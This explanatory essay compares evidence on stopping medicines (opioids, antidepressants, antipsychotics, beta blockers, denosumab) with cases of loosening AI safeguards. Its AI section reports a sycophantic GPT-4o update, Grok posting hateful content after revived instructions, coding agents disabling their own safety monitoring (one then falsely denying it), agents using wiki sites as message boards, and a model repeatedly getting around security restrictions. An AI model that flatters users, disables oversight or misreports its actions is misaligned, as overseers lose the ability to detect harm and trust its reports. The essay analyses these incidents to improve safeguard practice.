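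Comparing patients with themselves removes some of the differences between patients. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) did this for 19,377 people in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*. In the second year after a taper began, overdose or withdrawal events were 1.57 times as frequent as before it, and mental health crises were 1.52 times as frequent. Long-standing depression can't explain the increase, because it was there before the taper too. However, a patient's situation might have started getting worse shortly before the taper, and that could have been the reason for tapering.

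Some studies found no harm, or even a benefit. In British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* found no link between tapering and overdose among people without an opioid addiction. About 70% of the patients were on less than 50 mg a day, so many of the cuts were small. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (Zhou, Pak and colleagues, 2025) studied 12,866 people who had recently begun long-term use of high doses. All were patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system with a programme for safer opioid use. Those who started to taper within three months had about half the overdose rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.52).

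That result is based on only 75 overdoses, and selection bias may have run in the opposite direction here, if doctors tapered the patients who were recovering well. But a taper is plausibly safer when the patient has been on a high dose for months instead of years and the clinic keeps in touch. Together, the studies suggest that tapering harms some long-term patients, though probably fewer than Agnoli and colleagues' figures imply. They give little reason to think that cutting everyone's dose would make such patients safer.

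### How advice on starting became a limit for everyone

Opioid prescribing in the United States quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, and so did overdose deaths involving prescription opioids. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline to curb overuse. It advised doctors to avoid raising a patient's dose to the equivalent of 90 mg of morphine a day, or to justify the decision carefully, but many American patients had their existing doses cut.

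This advice was about raising doses. *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* (2019), by Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who also wrote the guideline, pointed out that the guideline did not suggest stopping opioids for people already taking more than 90 mg. For them, it recommended discussing the risks and slowly tapering the dose of those who agreed, perhaps over years. But some states used the figure to justify strict limits, in some cases as low as 30 mg, according to *Toward Safer Opioid Prescribing in HIV care (TOWER)*. Insurers and clinics used the guideline to justify ending coverage or prescriptions abruptly. Some doctors dismissed patients, and others applied the limits to people with cancer, whom the guideline excluded.

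The share of long-term patients whose doses fell rose slowly from 10.5% in 2008 to 13.7% in 2015. Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues found that it had reached 22.4% by 2017, and about 44% among people on 300 mg or more. In nearly a fifth of all tapers, the dose at some point fell by more than 40% a month. Doctors were under other pressures at the time, so the guideline can't account for the whole increase.

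The misuse probably happened in part because a number is easier to write into a law or a pharmacy's software than an instruction to "carefully justify." The reasoning was also flawed. High doses are more dangerous than low ones, but lowering the dose doesn't necessarily make a person safer once their body has adapted to it. Dowell, Haegerich and Chou acknowledged that little was known about the effects of reducing high doses in dependent patients.

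The CDC began to correct this in April 2019, the month of the FDA's warning, when it stated that its guideline "does not endorse mandated or abrupt dose reduction", as the American Medical Association reported in its *Advocacy spotlight on FDA and CDC issue clarifications on opioid prescribing guidelines*. A full revision followed in 2022. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) concluded that misuse of the earlier guideline had contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. It moved the dose figures from the main recommendations to the supporting notes, separated the advice for new patients from the advice for people already taking opioids, and stated that nobody should treat the guideline as an inflexible standard.

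The revision involved a tradeoff between practical detail and the risk of misuse. In the roughly 5,500 public comments on the draft, some people warned that vaguer recommendations would leave doctors without practical help, while others feared that any specific figure would end up in a law again. An AI company could face the same choice. For example, a rule that no new filter may wrongly block more than 1% of harmless requests would be a sensible limit on adding filters, but it would be dangerous if someone later used it to switch off every old filter above 1% on the same day.

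### Antidepressants and antipsychotics

Randomised trials of these drugs avoid the problem of doctors choosing whom to taper. The largest recent one for antidepressants is ANTLER, which Lewis and colleagues published in 2021. Its 478 patients, from 150 British general practices, had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued and half switched to a placebo over about two months, and no patient knew which group they were in. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued, or about one extra relapse for every six people who stopped.

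Some of the extra relapses may have been withdrawal effects. People who stop an antidepressant often become anxious and sleep badly, which can be mistaken for depression on a questionnaire. New symptoms such as dizziness or sensations like electric shocks point to withdrawal, but a patient can have withdrawal and a relapse at the same time. The two-month taper was also fairly quick by the standards of people who favour very small final doses.

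The 84-year-old woman might do better than the people in ANTLER, most of whom had had several episodes of depression. Her GP prescribed the antidepressant after her husband's death, and if that was her only episode, she may no longer have an illness for the drug to suppress. Even in the trial, 44% of those who stopped did not relapse within the year.

Antipsychotics block receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger. The brain may respond by becoming more sensitive to dopamine, and a sudden stop could then cause a rebound. The evidence for this is clearer in animals than in people. The danger of relapse is better established. In 2023 Moncrieff and colleagues published RADAR, a trial of 253 people in England with schizophrenia or another recurring psychosis. Half gradually reduced their dose over months, aiming to stop if they could, and the rest continued as before.

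After two years, 25% of the reduction group had been hospitalised for a relapse, compared with 13% of the others. The researchers had hoped that lower doses would improve social functioning, but they found no difference. Reducing the dose slowly did not remove the risk of relapse, which makes sense if the drug was still controlling an active illness. A patient with severe side effects might still reasonably accept that risk.

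### Two drugs with a rebound

Beta blockers protect the heart by blocking the receptors that adrenaline acts on. The heart responds by making more receptors. If the patient suddenly stops taking the drug, the extra receptors are exposed, and an ordinary amount of adrenaline can make the heart race or bring on angina or a heart attack. The danger is greatest in the first two weeks or so, and then the number of receptors falls.

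In 1990, Psaty and colleagues compared people with high blood pressure who had developed heart disease with similar people who had not. People who had recently stopped taking a beta blocker had about 4.5 times the usual risk of heart disease. Few people in the study had recently stopped, so the true figure could be from 1.1 to 18.5 times. The long-term effect of stopping looks far smaller. The French ABYSS trial, published in 2024, randomly assigned about 3,700 people who had once had a heart attack to stop or continue beta blockers. After a median of three years, 23.8% of those who stopped had died, had a heart attack or stroke, or gone into hospital with a heart or circulation problem, compared with 21.1% of those who continued. Hospital admissions accounted for most of the difference.

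Denosumab, an antibody injected every six months, works much more slowly. It blocks a signal that bone-dissolving cells need to mature. While it works, immature cells build up. Once it wears off, many of them mature together, and the body breaks down bone faster than it did before treatment. Within a year or two, patients lose most of the bone they had gained.

Cummings and colleagues reported in 2018 on 1,001 women who had stopped denosumab after taking part in a large trial. The women's rate of spinal fractures rose from 1.2 per 100 women per year during treatment to 7.1 afterwards. Among women who had stopped a placebo, the rate was 8.5, so by that measure the denosumab group had only lost its protection. But 61% of the women who had a spinal fracture after stopping denosumab had more than one, compared with 39% of those who had one after stopping the placebo. The numbers were small, but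 this difference and the surge in bone loss together suggest a true rebound in some women.

Stopping denosumab without a replacement can lead to several broken vertebrae. Doctors usually prevent this by prescribing a bisphosphonate, another bone drug, when the next injection would have been due. The 84-year-old woman is in her seventh year on a bone-strengthening drug. If it is a bisphosphonate, a break may be reasonable because the drug will stay in her bones for years. If it is denosumab, simply missing an injection could cause these fractures, yet a pharmacist who stopped it and checked on her after three months would find nothing wrong.

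### Medicines that patients stopped without much trouble

Many withdrawals go well, including some that doctors used to worry about. In the British OPTIMISE trial, Sheppard and colleagues studied 569 people aged 80 or over who took at least two blood pressure drugs and had a systolic pressure below 150. Half were assigned to stop one drug. After 12 weeks, 86% of this group still had a systolic pressure below 150, compared with 88% of the others. About a third of the group had gone back on the drug or never come off it. After a median of four years, 72% of the group assigned to stop a drug had died or been admitted to hospital as an emergency, compared with 77% of the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance.

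The French RETREAT-FRAIL trial, which Benetos and colleagues published in 2025, went further with frailer people. It included 1,048 nursing-home residents aged 80 or over who took blood pressure drugs and had a systolic pressure below 130. Staff followed a protocol to withdraw the drugs in steps for one group, while the other received usual care. Over about three years, 62% of the withdrawal group died, compared with 60% of the usual-care group. The trial didn't show that cutting back helped people live longer, but it found no sign of serious harm either.

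The evidence is weaker for preventive drugs as a whole. *Deprescribing preventive medications in older adults with advanced frailty* (Das, Shendage and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies of drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood clots and diabetes, with more than 33,000 participants in total. Deaths were 1.15 times as frequent among people who stopped the drugs, with a margin of error from 0.98 to 1.35. Das and colleagues conclude that stopping these drugs is safe, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

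This conclusion is too strong. If 20 of every 100 frail patients would die while staying on their drugs, this range corresponds to about 20 to 27 deaths per 100 among those who stop. Seven extra deaths per 100 would be a serious harm. The result is not statistically significant, but that only means the data are consistent with both no effect and a substantial one.

The result is better in the randomised trials alone, with a ratio of 0.98 (range 0.81 to 1.19). The higher overall figure therefore comes from the observational studies, in which doctors may have stopped the drugs because the patient was dying. The 15 studies are also not all independent, since two report on OPTIMISE and two on a single Norwegian trial. The evidence is fairly reassuring for blood pressure drugs, which six of the studies examined, but much less so for blood thinners, where all three studies were observational.

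Relapse also deserves more attention than it gets in studies that mainly count deaths, because a patient whose symptoms return may regret having stopped even if they are in no danger. *Limited Data* (Barry, 2019) summarises a review of 27 trials of stopping long-term drugs of many kinds. Serious problems were infrequent, but in five of the nine placebo-controlled trials that reported on relapse, it was clearly more common among people who stopped, by 14 to 50 percentage points.

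### What the dangerous cases have in common

The worst outcomes mostly involved drugs to which the body had adapted. A patient who stops taking opioids, benzodiazepines or beta blockers may for a time be worse off than someone who never took them. The people around an AI system can adapt to a filter in a similar way, though the system itself doesn't. A business that has relied on a developer's filter for two years may have let its own checks lapse, and removing the filter would then leave it more exposed than if it had never had one.

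Stopping a drug that is suppressing an active illness is also dangerous, as many people in RADAR found. A patient on such a drug can look exactly like one who has recovered, because the drug is keeping them well. The nearest equivalent among AI safeguards is a filter that has had no incidents while people are still trying to get past it. In both cases, tapering may give some warning of trouble, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem.

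When the body has adapted to a medicine, stopping it faster is more dangerous. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, faster opioid tapers had worse results. Denosumab is an exception because its effect wears off at its own pace and the patient needs a replacement drug instead of a taper.

Without follow-up, a manageable problem can become a disaster. Patients in OPTIMISE could restart their tablets if their blood pressure rose, and many did, so the trial shows that stopping is safe when patients have that option. Opioid patients whose clinics had dismissed them had no one to raise the dose again. Fenton, who was also senior author on Agnoli and colleagues' study, told UC Davis Health he feared that most people tapering opioids were not getting close follow-up. Follow-up also has to last as long as the danger, which is about two weeks for a beta blocker and more than a year for denosumab.

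## Cases in which AI safeguards were loosened or weakened

There is much less evidence on loosening AI safeguards than on stopping medicines. Most of it comes from companies' own accounts of single incidents, with some missing details supplied by journalists. A few cases are documented well enough to show what changed and what followed.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users and others that fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse.

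The protection against flattery was part of the model's training. In the last stage of training, the model's answers receive several scores, called reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scores well. OpenAI says its main reward signal had been limiting flattery. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and included changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal's influence.

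An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while two new signals both give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. With only the first new signal added, at 30% of the weight, the honest answer still wins, 7.1 to 6.9. With only the second added, at 10%, it wins 7.7 to 6.3. With both added, the main signal keeps 60% of the weight and the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8. Nobody has removed the safeguard, and testing each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

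When OpenAI tested the combined model, the results of its standard behaviour tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before launch. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and chose to launch the update, a decision it later called wrong.

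The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This weakening was accidental. The flattery is fairly easy to trace to the update as a whole, but much harder to trace to a specific change. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, the company described several changes that "may have played a part" and called this an early assessment.

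Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, and a vulnerable person could have received the same response. To show that the update caused this, someone would have had to give the previous version the same request.

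### Grok's old and new instructions

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where it publicly replies to posts. In May 2025 it inserted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. CNBC Africa reported that the company would publish Grok's standing instructions and add checks on its employees. xAI also says it tests the instructions before a release.

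Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well supported (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Fortune (2025) reported that xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased.

xAI says the other change was an accident. Late on July 7, a software update brought back instructions the company had retired. xAI has not explained why its usual tests didn't catch them.

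On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting. xAI switched off its replies after the update responsible had been live for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI then experimented with removing instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. A reviewer reading the list would probably have approved the last two, but they led Grok to join in when a thread was full of hate speech.

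These experiments are better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-4o, because xAI could remove one instruction and see what happened. But they don't rule out the deliberate change as a cause. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes a Grok post from July 5, two days before the update that xAI blamed, that repeated an antisemitic trope about who runs Hollywood studios.

That post was far milder than praise for Hitler, and the new instruction may not have caused it either. Czopek dates the instruction to the holiday weekend, while an expert quoted by Fortune dates the change to Monday, July 7. xAI seems to have had some doubts about the permission to be politically incorrect, since it removed the wording from the instructions for Grok 3, the model then in use. But The Decoder found a similar permission in the instructions for its successor, Grok 4. The revived instructions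 most likely caused the worst posts, and the new one probably contributed, though nobody outside xAI can measure how much.

### ChatGPT's mental-health and adult-content restrictions

OpenAI's next loosening was deliberate and announced in advance. ChatGPT had become cautious in conversations that touched on mental health, and it refused to write erotica. On October 14, 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the caution was meant to protect people with mental health problems but had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. OpenAI would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", as eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026) quotes the post. From December, age-verified adults would also be able to get erotica.

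Altman's first reason for confidence was that the company was satisfied with how ChatGPT now handled serious mental health issues, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. His second was that age checks would keep children out. The investor Mark Cuban told him the plan would backfire because parents would not trust those checks, Fortune (2025) reported.

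Cuban had a point, because even a good age check makes many mistakes when millions of people use it. In a hypothetical example, if 10 million teenagers used a chatbot and its software mistook one in 20 for adults, 500,000 would pass the check. OpenAI began rolling out age-prediction software in January 2026, later than it had first planned.

OpenAI twice delayed the launch of erotica in ChatGPT, at one point telling Axios that other work mattered to more users, and in March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it first wanted research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. That is sensible,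 but it suggests that the company set a launch date before it had the evidence. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the restrictions on erotica were still in force and the feature had no launch date.

OpenAI never released the erotica it announced, so no harm can be traced to it. The mental-health part of the announcement is harder to judge because outsiders can't tell from the phrase "in most cases" which restrictions the company meant to relax, or when. They therefore have no clear before and after to compare.

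In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after tests in which it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This is a reason to doubt that sorting users by age is enough to protect younger users. But the tests can't show that the relaxation a year earlier did any damage, since that would require running the same tests on an earlier version.

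### Agents that switched off their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents weakened a safeguard without being asked to. The agents were coding inside the company, where monitoring software looks for signs that an agent is acting against people's wishes and can alert the security team.

On October 3, an agent repairing a testing system turned off those alerts. Someone had told it earlier, during a different part of the job, not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it took this to include safety alerts. The second case was discovered on October 6. An agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitor so that the result would match the example it was copying, then told the user it had not done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep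 the safeguards and read routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

Nothing was tested beforehand, because no person had decided to change anything. OpenAI has since begun developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and is making the monitoring harder to disable. Neither ABC News nor The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports how long the monitoring was off.

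OpenAI did not rate the two cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), and the news reports describe no damage. This is less reassuring than it would be for a safeguard whose failures people can see, such as a swearing filter, because a company whose monitor is off has lost one of its ways of finding out about harm.

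The cases are hard to categorize because OpenAI didn't intend them, but each agent chose to do what it did. The company has suggested that the agents may have been too determined to finish the job, but has also said that it has no satisfying explanation. An innocent explanation is harder to accept for the second agent, because misreading an instruction in good faith wouldn't explain why it falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off, so these two were probably not flukes.

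### A restored model, and no reported harm

Loosening a safeguard seems to go well in some cases. In 2026 OpenAI paused access to one of its advanced models because the model had repeatedly got around security restrictions during internal work. The company later loosened this strict safeguard, replacing the pause with limited access under a new kind of monitoring that examines an agent's whole series of actions instead of judging each step alone.

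Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that the new monitoring caught significantly more of the bad actions, and that OpenAI rated those the monitoring missed as low severity. Several weeks later, the company had seen no major failure of the safeguards, so it had no reason to withdraw access again.

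OpenAI loosened this safeguard deliberately, much as a careful doctor would. It put a replacement in place, tested it on the problems that had led to the pause, restored only part of the access, and kept monitoring. Anthropic also acted deliberately when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, and it followed a similar order.

The good result is still weak evidence. Replaying old failures shows only whether the monitoring catches those failures, and the model might fail in new ways. A few weeks is also too short to reveal harms that take months to appear, such as the fractures after stopping denosumab. And "no major failure" depends on the company's own definition of "major".

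### Which clinical errors these resemble

Four mistakes recur in stopping medicines: stopping a drug that has no recorded indication, making several changes at once, skipping the taper and failing to follow up. Each of the troubled AI cases most closely resembles one of these mistakes.

| Case | Kind of change | Closest clinical error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Accidental weakening | Several changes at once |
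| Grok, July 2025 | New instruction, plus old ones revived by accident | No taper |
| ChatGPT restrictions, from October 2025 | Deliberate removal, partly abandoned | Incomplete record of the indication |
| OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | Removal that nobody authorised | No follow-up |

OpenAI made several changes at once in its GPT-4o update, like a doctor who adjusts three drugs on the same day. It tried the update on a few users first, which was something like a taper. But the trial missed the flattery in the model's answers because it mostly measured whether people liked them, and people tend to like flattery. A sleeping tablet trial that mostly measured whether patients liked the drug could similarly miss that they were becoming dependent on it.

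The case also partly resembles a medication review in which one of a drug's uses is missing from the notes. Suppose a man takes a beta blocker that his notes list for blood pressure but that also controls his angina. A doctor who lowers the dose because the man's blood pressure is fine will discover the second use when the chest pain starts. OpenAI's main reward signal similarly had a second use, which was to limit flattery. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but it had no pre-launch test that would have shown this protection weakening.

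xAI's explanation of the Grok episode mentions no staged release, and 16 hours was long enough for the posts to spread. A trial on a small share of replies might have caught the problem, because the bad posts were common and easy to recognise. The return of the retired instructions is more like a pharmacy mistake, in which a doctor stops a drug but nobody takes it off the repeat list, and a month later the patient is taking it again. The remedy is to delete a retired instruction properly, or at least to check that nothing can switch it back on.

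ChatGPT's restriction on erotica had at least two indications. The first was to keep explicit material from children, which age checks would have done. The second was the risk of adults becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, which age checks would not have addressed. OpenAI named this risk as a reason for more research only after it had announced the feature. If the company had written down both indications at the start, it might have seen that age checks could replace only part of the safeguard. It deserves some credit for stopping before the launch, because a missed indication does the least harm if it is found by then.

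The October cases are furthest from deprescribing, since nobody was supervising the change. They are more like a patient cancelling the blood tests that would show whether a drug is damaging the liver. The patient may feel fine, and the doctor, who no longer receives results, may see no sign of a problem. A better label on the monitor might not have helped much, because both agents had considered keeping it. A rule requiring a person's approval before an agent changes its own monitoring would not depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

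### Why incidents give no rate of failure

Published incidents can't be used to estimate how often loosening a safeguard goes wrong, because nobody knows how many safeguards companies have loosened without incident. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. One of the five is known to have gone wrong, but that isn't a failure rate for loosening safeguards, because each update combined many small adjustments, any of which might have strengthened or weakened a protection. A weakening that nobody noticed would also be counted as a success.

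Publicly known incidents are also unrepresentative, because they tend to be the ones that are easy to notice. Grok failed publicly on X, and users could recognise GPT-4o's flattery themselves. If a weakened filter helped someone write a more convincing fraudulent email, the victim would probably never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which safeguard had changed.

Companies choose much of what else becomes public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out which cases of unintended behaviour the company will disclose. It came with six reports covering the previous six months. The framework is voluntary and covers only unexpected or concerning behaviour, so it doesn't cover a change that went smoothly. OpenAI has also disclosed at least one episode only after journalists found it. According to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI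 agents used a wiki as a springboard*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and the company then acknowledged that they had used wiki sites as message boards. OpenAI itself says that the industry lacks clear standards for disclosure.

Suppose one company loosens 1,000 safeguards and another loosens 200, and 20 of the changes at each company cause harm. Their true failure rates are 2% and 10%. If the public hears about 10 of the harmful changes and 5 of the harmless ones at each company, both will appear to fail two-thirds of the time. A third company that disclosed more of its failures would look worse than either, even if it was the most careful of the three.

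The FDA's reports of patients harmed by sudden opioid withdrawal had the same limitation but were still worth acting on. A single well-described case can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happens. Before April 2025, a developer might have doubted that several changes that each looked harmless could together cause harm. To measure how often such failures happen, companies would have to log every loosening on the day they made it, before anyone knew the outcome, and report on all of them after a fixed time.

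The same gap affects the lessons companies draw from their own incidents. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided to give its expert testers' impressions more weight, and to block a launch because of them even when the measurements look good. This is probably right, because the testers noticed something the measurements didn't show. But the public knows about their unease only because the launch went badly. If testers feel slightly uneasy about half of all updates, and most of those turn out fine, their unease is a poor reason to cancel an update, though it still justifies a closer look. OpenAI could check this in its records of past launches, if someone wrote down the testers' impressions at the time.

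## Watching for harm after removal, and restoring what is needed

When the 84-year-old woman stops her stomach protector, she needs to know what to watch for, how long to watch, and whom to ring. If the drug is a proton pump inhibitor, the usual kind, her pharmacist can use a short chart by Farrell, Pottie and colleagues, the *Proton Pump Inhibitor (PPI) Deprescribing Algorithm* (2018). The pharmacist checks on her after 4 and 12 weeks and asks about heartburn, indigestion, regurgitation and pain in the upper abdomen. If a patient can't describe their symptoms, the pharmacist looks for loss of appetite, weight loss and agitation.

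Farrell and colleagues also decided in advance what would justify restarting the drug. Occasional heartburn would not, because the patient can take an antacid. If symptoms last three to seven days and interfere with normal activity, the clinician tests for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection that may be the cause, and considers returning to the previous dose. Waiting a few days makes sense because stopping a PPI abruptly can make the stomach briefly produce extra acid. *Deprescribing proton pump inhibitors* explains that this can feel just like the original symptoms.

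The antidepressant needs closer follow-up. NICE advises agreeing regular dates for adjusting the taper, making sure the patient knows whom to contact, and giving one person overall responsibility for the prescription where possible. The patients interviewed for *The patient's perspectives of safe and routine proactive deprescribing in primary care* wanted follow-up, but the intervals they suggested ranged from a week to a year, and they were happy to let the professional decide. Much of the follow-up can happen by telephone. An Italian position statement, *Medication review and deprescribing in different healthcare settings*, recommends a standard questionnaire for these calls so the answers don't depend on who calls.

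### Withdrawal or relapse?

*Distinguishing relapse from antidepressant withdrawal* (Horowitz and Taylor, 2022) gives the example of a 52-year-old woman who had taken the SSRI sertraline for eight years, since her father's death. Her GP planned a six-week taper. Near the end, she became tearful, sleepless and extremely anxious, and the GP diagnosed a relapse.

Her history points to withdrawal instead. The symptoms began a few days after a dose cut. She was also dizzy and unsteady, and felt "zaps" in her head when she moved her eyes, none of which had happened in the episode after her father died. She had slept a lot then, but now she couldn't sleep. She had also had milder symptoms like these when she forgot her tablets on weekends away, and they had gone within hours of the next dose. The right response was to go back to 50 mg, let her settle, and then reduce the dose in much smaller steps.

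A doctor can look for the same signs of withdrawal in other patients: an early start, physical symptoms that the original illness never caused, and relief within days of restarting the drug, whereas a relapse would take weeks to respond. After a small dose reduction, withdrawal symptoms also tend to peak within a couple of weeks and then fade, a pattern that a relapse doesn't follow.

The clearest demonstration is a 1998 trial by Rosenbaum and colleagues, described by Horowitz and Taylor. The researchers secretly replaced the antidepressants of people who had recovered from depression with a placebo for five to eight days. Four or more withdrawal symptoms appeared in 66% of those on paroxetine and 60% of those on sertraline, but in only 14% of those on fluoxetine, which takes weeks to leave the body. Scores on depression questionnaires also rose in the paroxetine and sertraline groups. After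 the researchers secretly restored the real drug, withdrawal and depression scores both fell within a week.

These clues are not always reliable. Withdrawal from fluoxetine may not begin for weeks, and some people have withdrawal symptoms for months or years, so symptoms that start late or last a long time may still be withdrawal. Restarting the drug also works less reliably if the patient has been unwell for weeks, so the doctor must recognise the problem early to learn much from the response.

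### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If the 52-year-old woman had accepted the first diagnosis, she might have gone back to her full dose permanently. She would have kept the weight gain and fatigue that made her want to stop, and believed she had a lasting illness. A doctor who misreads withdrawal may also add a second drug to treat it, according to *Deprescription of Psychotropics in Children and Adolescents*, and that would start a prescribing cascade.

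Nobody has measured how often doctors mistake antidepressant withdrawal for relapse. In Australia people take antidepressants for about four years on average, although guidelines typically recommend 6 to 12 months for a single episode of depression. *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice* lists this mistake as one of several causes of long use, along with a lack of medication reviews and patients' wrong belief that treatment is for life.

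Researchers can make the same mistake. In *Intervention to Manage and Prevent Overuse of Potentially Inappropriate Medications in Dialysis*, 7 of 17 patients had trouble after reducing or stopping a drug, and the researchers recorded all seven cases as a return of symptoms such as pain. Six of the seven had been taking gabapentinoids, which can cause withdrawal effects, so some of these cases may have been withdrawal instead.

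Horowitz and Taylor think the error affects much of the evidence that antidepressants prevent relapse. In an analysis of 31 trials, 41% of people who stopped taking the drugs relapsed, compared with 18% of those who continued. But the average taper lasted five days, and none of the trials measured withdrawal symptoms specifically. In another set of trials, which lasted 39 weeks on average, 70% of the difference between the groups arose in the first 12 weeks, when withdrawal is most likely. Horowitz and Taylor conclude that there is no robust evidence that the drugs prevent relapse.

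That conclusion seems too strong. In the 31 trials, the drugs reduced relapses by a similar proportion after the first year, when withdrawal should mostly have passed, though this finding rests on only 35 relapses. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, 103 people tapered over an average of 50 days. About 35% relapsed and 29% had a withdrawal syndrome, but a model based on withdrawal symptoms and anxiety identified only 1 of 9 relapses among patients it had not seen before. If most relapses were really withdrawal, the model should have done better. Withdrawal probably exaggerates the benefit of staying on the drug, but we don't know by how much.

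### A spike after removing a filter

A company that removes a filter can face a similar puzzle. If reports of harmful answers triple the following week, people may be testing the change out of curiosity, the misuse the filter was added to stop may have returned, or the company may be hearing about more of what was already happening. If it always assumes the misuse has returned, it will restore filters it doesn't need and be reluctant to try again.

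| Evidence | Users testing the change | Original misuse returning | Better reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Starts within hours of the news, fades in a week or two | Continues or grows | Starts with press coverage, more reviewers or a new report button |
| Accounts | Many, with one or two attempts each | Fewer, with repeated attempts | Much the same as before |
| Content | Wording copied from social media, few follow-up questions | Matches the risk in the inventory, with practical follow-up questions | Much the same as before |
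| Harmful share of a random sample | Rises, then falls | Rises and stays up | Unchanged |

The last row is the most useful, because a random sample doesn't depend on who chooses to complain. Suppose that before the change, reviewers read 1,000 conversations each week and found 2 harmful ones. After the change they are nervous, so they read 5,000 each week and find 10. The count is five times as high, but the rate is still 0.2%.

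*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that media attention and lawsuits can increase reports of a drug's side effect, and that doctors find more problems in patients they watch closely. It recommends comparing the number of reports with the number expected in similar people who don't take the drug. An AI company can make a better comparison if some of its users still have the filter. If reports rise just as much among those users, the removal probably didn't cause the rise, though publicity about it might have.

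Restarting a filter is less informative than restarting a drug, because the filter will reduce harmful answers whether the requests come from curious users or criminals. The company learns more from whether people keep trying once the filter is back on. Even a burst of requests from curious users deserves attention, since one of them may find a trick and publish it.

### What a harm-free month can show

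If no reports come in, the company may conclude that the filter was unnecessary. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they followed, and for how long. Of the 37 studies covered in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, three suggested that no harm had occurred without explaining how anyone had checked.

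There is a simple rule for the second question. If harm occurs with probability p in each use, and uses are independent, then:

Chance of no harm in n uses = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a company has seen no harm in n uses, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. After 300 harm-free uses, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Now suppose that a harm occurs once in a million uses, and that a staged release covers 100,000 uses a week. To support a limit of one in a million, the company needs 3 million harm-free uses:

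3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000 uses

3,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 30 weeks

The company probably won't get 30 harm-free weeks. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the company should expect three harms in that time and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. A long harm-free run is likely only if the rate is well below the limit.

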